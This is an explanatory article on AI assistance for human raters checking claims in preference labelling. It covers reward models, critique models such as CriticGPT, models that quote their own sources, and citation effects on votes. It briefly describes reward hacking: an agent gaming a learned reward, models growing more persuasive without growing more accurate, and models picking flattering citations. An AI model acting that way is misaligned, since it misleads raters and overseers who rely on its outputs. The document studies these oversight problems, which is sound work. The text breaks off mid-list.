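# AI Assistance for Checking Claims During Preference Rating

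## Preference labels and the cost of checking claims

AI assistance for checking claims during preference rating uses AI tools to help people check whether the statements in AI-written answers are true while they choose between those answers. Developers of language models pay these people, known as raters, annotators or contractors, to read two answers to the same question and record which is better. Each record is called a preference label, and developers use large numbers of these labels to train later models. A rater who chooses on impression can reward a false statement without noticing. Looking the statement up would often prevent that, but it takes much longer than reading the answer. The tools are meant to make checking faster.

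### From a comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and why it mattered, and a model writes two answers. Answer A reads, "In November 1859 the Suez Canal opened amid dazzling ceremony, and overnight it redrew the map of trade, sparing ships the long voyage around Africa." Answer B reads, "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869. Ships sailing between Europe and Asia no longer had to go around Africa." B has the right date. A's date is ten years too early, but the error is easy to miss because digging began in 1859.

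The rater sees two answers and marks a preference on a scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Projects that used the eight-point scale still reduced each mark to a binary signal before training, keeping only which answer the rater preferred. That signal doesn't record the rater's reasons or whether the rater checked a claim, such as a date.

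Developers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert breaks into three steps. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. The reward model is a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

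Most reward models rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a partly trained reward model scores Answer A at 1.5 and Answer B at 0.5. From the gap of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater looked up the date and picked B, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training then pushes the scores in the opposite direction about 2.7 times as strongly, because the strength of the push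 is proportional to the probability the formula gave to the rejected answer.

Suppose 100 raters label the pair and 70 choose A. The loss on this pair alone is lowest when the formula returns 0.7, which happens at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favour. If 10,000 raters label it and 7,000 choose A, the gap is still about 0.85. Extra labels average out careless slips, but they don't correct a shared error, which is a mistake that most raters make for the same reason. Real datasets rarely have thousands of labels for one pair, but a shared error can also persist across thousands of different pairs if raters keep preferring confident prose.

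Once trained, the reward model scores the language model's new answers in place of human raters, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count this as an advantage, since reinforcement learning needs far more feedback than people can usually give. But it also means that a mistake in the labels can affect many more answers than people rated. They reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model, and its predicted score rose while its real game score collapsed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the general problem to the data. Reward models learn what people approved of, which can differ from what was good, and a language model can exploit the difference, for instance by becoming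 more convincing to raters without becoming more accurate.

### Cheap and verified labels

A cheap label is one that the rater gives on impression. On the canal pair the rater reads both answers, finds A livelier and more assured, sees nothing that looks wrong, and picks A. There is some evidence that assurance itself does part of the work here. The experimenters behind *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used added instructions to make a model's answers more or less assertive, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with experts'. The crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, and they were less likely to spot the errors in assertive answers. (The instruction to be less assertive also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so tone was not the only thing it changed. But the link between assertiveness and apparent accuracy also held when the experimenters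 went by how assertive each answer seemed, whatever the instruction.)

A verified label takes more steps. The rater first has to find the claims. Answer A contains at least two that matter, the opening date and the shorter voyage, plus a remark about redrawing the map of trade "overnight" that is hard to confirm or refute. The rater then searches and reads the results. Pages about the canal mention both 1859 and 1869, so a rater who only skims for the year in Answer A will find it and may wrongly accept it. The rater needs to find the sentence that says when the canal opened. Finally, the rater judges each claim and weighs the false date against everything else about the two answers.

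Checking these claims is not difficult, but there are few shortcuts. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, but they name yes-or-no questions as an exception. A bare date is close to that exception, because to check "1859" the rater has to find out when the canal opened, which is half of what the user asked.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how long checking takes, though for single sentences rather than pairs of answers. In the study, 475 people recruited through the study platform Prolific did their own online research to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that pace, a pair of answers with three factual sentences each would take about 14 minutes, perhaps less where the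 answers share claims.

Participants also made many mistakes despite checking. They agreed with the reference label, a trusted answer from higher-quality raters, only 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority raised agreement only to 80.6%. If five raters each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. How the study handled ties may explain part of the shortfall, but the main cause is probably that some sentences misled most of the people who checked them. Verified labels can therefore still contain shared errors, as labels based on impressions can.

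Money limits how much checking anyone buys. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgement from an AI model costs less than a cent. He doesn't give separate prices for human labels with and without checking. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. For factual claims, this seems to understate the bias in human labels, because raters' tendency to trust assertive answers is a bias that collecting more cheap labels would not remove.

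### What a check can settle

Many preferences involve no claim that a rater could look up. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which depends only on what readers like. Developers collect preference labels largely because nobody can write down what readers like as a rule.

Most pairs differ in both checkable facts and matters of taste. In the canal pair, the date is checkable and the liveliness of the prose is a matter of taste. Raters can't look up how much a wrong date should count against livelier prose, but a developer can give them a rule, for example that an answer with a false central fact always loses. Without such a rule, a rater could learn that Answer A has the wrong decade and still prefer it. A check may also show that both answers are right or both are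 wrong, which leaves the choice open. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a preference dataset is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

Fact-checking tools can't fix problems with the preferences themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference to report and make one up on the spot. Even raters with stable preferences can interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgements about harm and values, so the figure doesn't apply to factual claims such as dates, but it does mean that a dataset with every fact checked could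 still be a poor record of what people want.

### Critiques, evidence and verdicts

Here, "assistant" means the AI tool that the rater consults, not the model that wrote the answers. Assistants differ in the input they receive and in what they show the rater.

| Assistant | What it takes in | What the rater sees | Example for Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique model | A question and an answer | A written account of problems in the answer | "The opening date looks wrong, and 'overnight' exaggerates." |
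| Evidence-only assistance | A claim or a sentence | Search results and verbatim quotations, with no reasoning or conclusion | A passage that dates the opening to November 1869 |
| Verdict | A claim, a sentence or a whole answer | "Accurate" or "inaccurate", sometimes with reasons and a confidence figure | "Inaccurate" |

These kinds of help differ in how much of the checking they leave to the rater. A critique points to the date, but a careful rater still has to confirm that the complaint is right. With evidence, the rater doesn't have to search but still has to read it and decide whether the claim is true. With a verdict, the rater only has to decide how much it should count in the preference rating. One system can supply more than one kind of help. Jain and colleagues trained a model to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a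 rating, and then varied how much of that output they showed to raters.

Each kind of assistance can mislead a rater. In its summary of earlier experiments, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that critique models also invent problems. For the canal pair, a critique might wrongly object to Answer B's correct date. An evidence tool might return a true passage about the start of digging in 1859, which a hurried rater could take as support for Answer A. A verdict of "accurate" on Answer A, given without reasons, would contain nothing to help the rater notice the error.

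### Scalable and amplified oversight

The idea of helping raters with AI came from a general concern about supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrated the problem with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on quick signals such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper called this problem scalable oversight and suggested combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones, which is close to the choice between verified labels and quick ones. Two years later, Leike and colleagues proposed that AI systems help with the evaluation itself. In their example, a user who doesn't want to read a whole machine-written novel gets help from simpler systems that summarise the plot and check the grammar,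 and the user's better-informed feedback then trains the system that writes the novels. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the system being trained. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists other proposals of this kind, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and self-critique. Researchers at Google DeepMind now prefer the term amplified oversight because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also mean supervising a large number of inputs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues make amplified oversight part of their first line of defence against AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, because they expect that humans alone won't be able to supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

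### Time and accuracy

An assistant could save a rater time, make the rater's labels more accurate, both, or neither, and a result on one is weak evidence about the other. If a verdict tool wrongly passes the date in Answer A and the rater accepts the verdict within twenty seconds, the label is quick but wrong. If a critique model lists five complaints about each answer and only one is sound, a conscientious rater may reach the right label but do more work than an unaided search would have taken. A good quotation might improve both speed and accuracy, but it would be useless to a rater who already knew the date.

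A fair test therefore has to give the same kind of items to raters with and without the assistant, record the minutes per label, and separately score the labels against reference labels. A buyer needs both results to calculate the price per correct label. The test's definition of a correct answer also matters. Most experiments on these tools measure whether people found an error or judged a claim correctly, as Jain and colleagues did with their sentences. A preference label also requires raters to weigh the answers against each other, so a rater who correctly judges the canal's opening date can still give the reward model a label favoring Answer A.

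## Critique models that point out errors to raters

OpenAI published two detailed studies of raters working with a critique model, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. In both, raters who had the critiques reported more errors than raters who worked alone. Both teams also showed critiques to people choosing the better of two answers, a task much closer to preference rating, but found no reliable gain in accuracy.

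### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to look for flaws in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer passage. In one example, a summary of a story's setting describes a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should say the setting is a video game. A rater skimming the story could easily miss this, but with the critique they can confirm it in seconds, because the story's last words are "Minecraft Steve".

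The model learned to write critiques by imitating ones that people had written. It also learned to write summaries and to estimate whether a summary contained any flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could copy any of them into their own list. They edited only about 15% of the critiques they copied.

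Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without assistance, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions. But raters also found more major and critical flaws, and modestly more inaccuracies.

To check whether assisted raters listed more complaints only because they accepted whatever the model suggested, Saunders and colleagues had people hide a flaw in summaries they wrote and record what it was. Assisted raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unassisted raters. The people who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of complaints from assisted raters to be valid, and 73% of those from unassisted raters. Complaints were therefore about as reliable with assistance as without it, but there were more of them,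 so the number of invalid complaints rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Assistance didn't make raters finish sooner. In an earlier round, Saunders and colleagues compared no critiques, four and eight:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

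Minutes per flaw, calculated by dividing the other two columns, fell by almost half, while minutes per summary barely changed. The same data can therefore make a tool look much faster or no faster, depending on whether time is divided by flaws or by summaries. The experiment was not a good test of speed, since raters were told to take as long as they needed to cover nearly every flaw.

The critique model also learned from the same pool of raters that it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written. It can help a tired or hurried rater catch errors that a careful colleague would notice. But if the whole pool tends to overlook some kind of error, the model will probably overlook it too, and the labels won't account for it.

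### What a model can detect and what it writes down

An assistant can only help a rater with a flaw that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could detect bad summaries that it couldn't criticise. They had the model write two summaries of the same passage, then chose between them in two ways. The first was to keep the summary that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model critique each summary, have a person judge how valid and severe each critique was, and keep the summary with the milder critique. If choosing by the model's estimate yields better summaries than choosing by its critiques, the estimate contains information that the critiques leave out.

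For summaries, the bare estimate did pick better ones, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. The result varied with the task, though. The estimate also did better on a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and on reading-comprehension questions. (The critique method has a small built-in advantage, because a person checks each critique before it counts.)

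A model may mark a summary down because it detected flaws that it left out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might instead recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries are often flawed, and mark the summary down without having found anything wrong in it. A rater couldn't do much with that information. Either way, a rater who sees no serious critique shouldn't conclude that the answer is sound.

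McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues looked for the same gap in computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), with less clear results. They trained separate models only to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these detectors was most confidently wrong, critique models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So a model can sometimes describe a flaw that a similar model trained only to give a yes-or-no answer misses.

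### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built a critique model called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of an answer and comments on each. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with the characters "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly objects that someone could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. For example, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass. In the same critique, CriticGPT also complains that the function opens files only for reading, which is a much weaker point. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT exaggerates the severity of some of its complaints.

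Saunders and colleagues trained their critique model by imitation, but CriticGPT also learned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. That requires raters to pick the best of several critiques, and judging a critique can be as hard as judging the code. If a critique makes an obscure complaint about a software library, the rater may not know whether it is right. And if every critique misses the same bug, the rater will probably miss it too.

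McAleese and colleagues got around this by having the raters, whom they call contractors, put the bugs there themselves:

1. A rater takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to introduce a subtle bug. In one example, the original code creates *n* separate empty lists. The edited version looks equivalent but creates *n* references to a single list, so that changing one changes them all.
2. The rater explains the bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
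3. The rater runs an existing critique model on the edited code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the model catches it every time, the rater tries a harder bug. (McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this strictly.)
4. The rater compares four critiques, three from models and one made from the rater's own explanation. They score each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a trivial complaint or a fake problem, and how good it was overall.
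5. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

By inserting a bug, the rater in effect creates the reference label before judging any critiques. Raters agreed with each other much more about whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than about whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. Critique models trained only on unedited code did much worse in automated tests, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to the lower agreement among raters on that code. A developer could presumably insert factual errors in the same way, for example by changing 1869 to 1859 in a correct answer about the Suez Canal.

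The drawback of training on bugs that people insert is that they differ from the mistakes models make. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than the natural ones raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The people who choose which bugs to insert therefore influence what the assistant will overlook.

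### Missed problems and invented ones

A critique with more complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include something false or petty. McAleese and colleagues distinguish hallucinated bugs, which don't exist, from nitpicks, which may be true but hardly matter. Both take up the rater's time, and a rater who believes a hallucinated bug can also choose the wrong label.

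To control this trade-off, they added a search that runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique. The program forces the model to begin by quoting part of the answer, since a quotation has to be followed by a complaint. It generates four versions, scores them with the reward model and keeps the best two. It then makes the model add another quotation and complaint to each, again in four versions, and repeats this until it has done four rounds. That produces 4 critiques in the first round and 8 in each of the other three, or 28 in total. The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

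$$r + \lambda h$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique quotes, and $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses. Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one scores 1.4 and quotes five. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Raising $\lambda$ gives critiques that catch more bugs and invent more of them, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. In most of the experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a setting that produced four quoted passages on average.

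The researchers don't know which setting is best for preference rating. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of labels at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, which they considered too expensive. The answer probably also depends on the raters. Those who check every complaint can cope with a long list, though it takes them longer, but those who accept complaints unchecked would do better with a short, reliable one.

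### Raters with and without the critic

McAleese and colleagues drew the raters for their human study from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. These raters reported a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes to critique one answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Some worked alone, while others started from CriticGPT's critique, which they could edit, cut or extend. Additional raters then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written each one.

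Raters using CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than raters working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of raters working alone. Their edits help explain these results. Raters often deleted a CriticGPT comment or left it unchanged, and less often added comments of their own. They were mainly filtering the model's comments, and they let some invented problems through.

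CriticGPT alone also caught far more of the inserted bugs than raters alone did. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because the raters wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries or the bugs were hard. They point out that better programmers could surely beat the model. But a developer buying preference labels would hire from roughly the same pool as the study did.

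In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures preference rather than accuracy. Other raters preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones about 60% of the time (60.4% on natural bugs), where 50% would mean no difference. In the same setting, raters preferred critiques that CriticGPT wrote alone to unassisted human critiques 62.8% of the time, so adding a person made no obvious difference to how much raters liked the result. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects such preferences and can make a critique model look better than it is.

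The study also doesn't show that CriticGPT saves time. McAleese and colleagues don't compare how long raters took with and without the model, and the 50-minute figure is for writing a full critique, which is much more work than marking a preference.

### Answers first rated "flawless"

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers from real training data, all of which a rater had marked "flawless" and most of which had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person decided that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise, when a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

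The 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% isn't limited to those answers, so the difference doesn't show that critiques make raters four times as good at finding missed errors. Suppose an unassisted second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60, unassisted raters would mark down 24% of the flagged answers too. In that case, the critiques would have helped to choose which answers to review, a use that a later section takes up, without improving raters' judgement.

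That case is extreme because it requires CriticGPT to flag all 60. Suppose instead that the 250 flagged answers include only 30 of them. Unassisted raters would then mark down 12% of the flagged answers, and the other 12 percentage points would come from people changing their minds after reading a critique. Some of those changes would correct real mistakes, and others would come from persuasive but wrong complaints. McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of answers CriticGPT flagged, and they had no reference labels for these answers, so the two percentages aren't enough to separate these effects.

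People who have just read a model's complaint are also poor judges of whether the complaint was right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives an example from subjective labelling tasks, which 410 people did with or without a model's suggested labels. People who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. Models then looked much more accurate when scored against those labels than against labels from unassisted people. The 24% could be too high for the same reason.

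A fair test would have raters judge the flagged answers, with a random half seeing the critiques, and compare both groups' ratings with reference labels. Until someone does that, the "flawless" result is good evidence that a single human rating misses many problems and that CriticGPT can help locate them, but weak evidence that reading a critique makes a rater more accurate.

### Choosing between two answers

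To give a preference label, a rater has to choose between answers, and a list of flaws isn't enough to decide which is better. In the canal example, a critique model might object that Answer A has the wrong date and exaggerates, and that Answer B is dull and leaves out the ceremony. Each answer then has two objections against it, so the rater can't choose between them by counting.

Saunders and colleagues began with comparisons, but switched to listing flaws because comparisons were harder to work with. In the comparison experiment, they showed critiques to individual raters who were choosing between answers, and used the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the reference label. Raters with critiques chose faster. Their choices also agreed significantly more often with the reference label when people had written the critiques, but when the model had written them, the improvement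 was small enough to be noise. The reference label was weak, because if a critique helped a rater see an error that all five unassisted raters had missed, the experiment would have counted the assisted rater as wrong.

McAleese and colleagues used a better reference label, based on automatic tests. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Raters saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to say which was correct, without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but used only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, and it was much weaker than the models available in 2026. Critiques might therefore still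 improve preference labels, but this experiment is the most direct test in either study, and it found no significant benefit even though similar critics were good at finding inserted bugs.

Neither team trained a model on labels from assisted raters to see whether it turned out better. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but say they couldn't afford it, so they assume that catching more bugs leads to better models. They add that this assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases from the labels while adding consistent biases of its own.

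### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was starting to bring similar models into its labelling work. Its most detailed later account of a critique tool, however, describes one for software engineers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. They say CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT received only a question and a short answer, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code. In their evaluation, this helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

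Trębacz and colleagues also made a different choice about missed and invented problems. They accept that the reviewer will miss some bugs, because engineers stop using a tool that is often wrong. In their view, a comment is worth showing only if it has a positive value on this formula:

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $p$ is the chance that the comment is correct, $S$ is what a correct comment saves, $V$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $F$ is the harm that a false alarm does.

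Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 15. A comment with a 40% chance of being correct saves 24 − 10 − 9 = 5 minutes on average. At a 30% chance, the result is 18 − 10 − 10.5 = −2.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. Trębacz and colleagues contrast this with the automatic checks they use while training a model, which can be over-sensitive because nobody has to read what they flag. A tool for preference raters also serves training, but a person has to read what it flags, so the calculation should include the time spent checking.

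Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a useful measure of whether people act on a critique, but an engineer can act on a bad comment or ignore a good one. A more direct approach is to have experts grade each critique, as three experienced data scientists did for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of AI-written criticisms of other AI systems' work. They marked whether each criticism was right, pointed to a real error but explained it badly, or should never have appeared. The second category is useful because a rater can still benefit from a critique that points to the right sentence for the wrong reason. Neither these marks nor the 52.7% figure accounts for errors the critic missed.

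Missed errors are a particular concern at OpenAI because the same underlying model both writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer's comments lead to a change 46% of the time on code the model wrote by itself, compared with 53% on code written by people. They take this as a sign that the reviewer is still effective on the model's own code. But if the model has a blind spot that affects both its writing and its reviewing, the reviewer won't comment on the resulting errors, and neither percentage will reflect them.

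Even a correct comment can take a long time to confirm. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said she had more than once thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour's work that it was right. She also said the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Preference raters are always in that position because they judge answers they didn't write.

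In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment to measure how automated reviews affect the time developers spend reviewing code. They had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. Developers reviewed some programs alone, some with a review from GPT-4, and some with a review that named every planted problem, which the experimenters had written but presented as automatic. Developers with GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it reported. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no additional serious ones, and they mostly looked at the parts of the code that the review mentioned. Neither kind of review saved time. Even with a complete and correct review, developers still had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

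Reports from companies are smaller and rely more on opinion. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers agreed that a review tool had saved them time, while two complained that reviews were factually incorrect and three that reviews focused on irrelevant parts of the code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) covers a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred getting an AI review at the start to asking an AI questions as they went along, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

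The most encouraging result on time comes from translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it. When a model had already marked the likely errors, the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and rating quality stayed the same. Some of that drop could come from raters marking more errors, as in the summary experiment, where time per flaw fell and time per summary didn't. But translation also suits this kind of help because a rater can check a marked phrase against the original sentence beside it, whereas a rater told that the canal's opening date looks wrong still has to look it up.

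## How search tools and automated fact-checkers produce evidence and verdicts

When a critique questions the Suez Canal's opening date, the rater still has to look the date up. Search tools can do this for the rater. Some developers have trained the answering model to quote its sources, so raters read the answer and its evidence together. Others run a separate checker that collects evidence about the finished answer and can also give a verdict.

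### Answers that quote their own sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions, most of them from Reddit. At each step the model issues a command, such as a search, a click or a scroll. It can also quote a passage, and if the passage appears on the current page, the program saves it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer.

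The quotations were meant to spare raters from doing their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters only had to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable source backed it up or it was common knowledge. A rater read one answer with its sources, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well each claim was supported, repeated this for the other answer, and then chose between them. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, even though raters could skip the intermediate marks nine times out of ten for most of the project.

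Ten minutes isn't much less than the roughly 14 estimated earlier for checking a pair of short answers without help. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because WebGPT's answers were whole paragraphs on open-ended questions. But they suggest that even with ready-made quotations, checking takes far longer than giving a quick label. Training used only the final choice, not the marks on individual claims.

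Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tried to make the evidence quicker to read. Their model, GopherCite, accompanies each answer with a single quotation and the title of the page it came from. As the model writes a quotation, the program allows only text that appears word for word in the source. An earlier Google system, LaMDA, had shown only a link, so readers had to find the relevant passage themselves. GopherCite's raters judged whether an answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. They rated the best version's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation.

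DeepMind then used the same idea in Sparrow, a chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). When raters chose between the chatbot's factual statements, they saw search evidence beside them. For factual questions, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time.

### Supported claims and true claims

It is easier to judge whether a quotation supports a claim than whether the claim is true, but the two judgments can differ. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotations marked 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported. Raters who instead saw lists of known correct and incorrect answers marked only 22.2% as truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" to a question about what drinking Red Bull gives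 you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" to a question about what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Better searching wouldn't entirely fix this. Few web pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that gives this true answer has little to quote. Menick and colleagues give a similar example, "No US President was ever an AI researcher". No short passage can support that claim, because the evidence would be a list of every president's occupations. A rater who has to reject unsupported claims would mark down some true answers like these.

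The more serious weakness is that the model chooses the evidence for its own answers. It could quote one striking study accurately and leave out several that failed to reproduce the result. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not represent the evidence fairly. GopherCite's raters and reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the document, so they could not penalise a quotation that was misleading out of context.

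Comparing two answers offers some protection. If Answer A supports "1859" with a passage about the start of digging, and Answer B quotes a passage that dates the opening to 1869, the rater can see that something is wrong. But both answers often come from the same model, and if they make the same mistake, their quotations may well agree. Both teams suggest training a second model to look for evidence against each claim, which is a form of debate.

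### Citations and user preference

Search Arena provides some evidence on how citations affect preference labels themselves. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions and chose between answers from two anonymous models with web search. To see which features went with winning, they added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

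$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B+\beta x)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, $x$ is the difference between the answers on some feature, measured on a common scale, and $\beta$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Answers with more citations won more often ($\beta$ = 0.209).

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model read the cited pages and judge whether each one supported, contradicted, or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. One extra unit of supporting citations multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34 (coefficient 0.29), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations multiplied them by about 1.31 (coefficient 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

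These are correlations, and longer answers, which have room for more citations, also won more often. The voters also weren't paid raters with instructions to read the sources. Still, the result suggests that many people treat a citation as a sign of quality without opening it. A reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to reward citations whether or not they supported the answer's claims. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have expected some effect of this kind, because when they compared a search model with its non-search version in an ordinary chat setting, they turned off the search model's citations to avoid biasing the vote.

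### A separate checker, step by step

A separate checker removes the answering model's control over the evidence. The rater assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind is a well-documented example. It is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from demonstrations by trained human fact-checkers, who used the same search tool and followed the same steps as the model. Their worked example checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C:

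1. The model splits the sentence into factual claims. Here there are two, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value.
2. It searches the web, one query after another, until it has enough to judge each claim. A query returns about five results, each with a link and a snippet that is usually a couple of sentences long.
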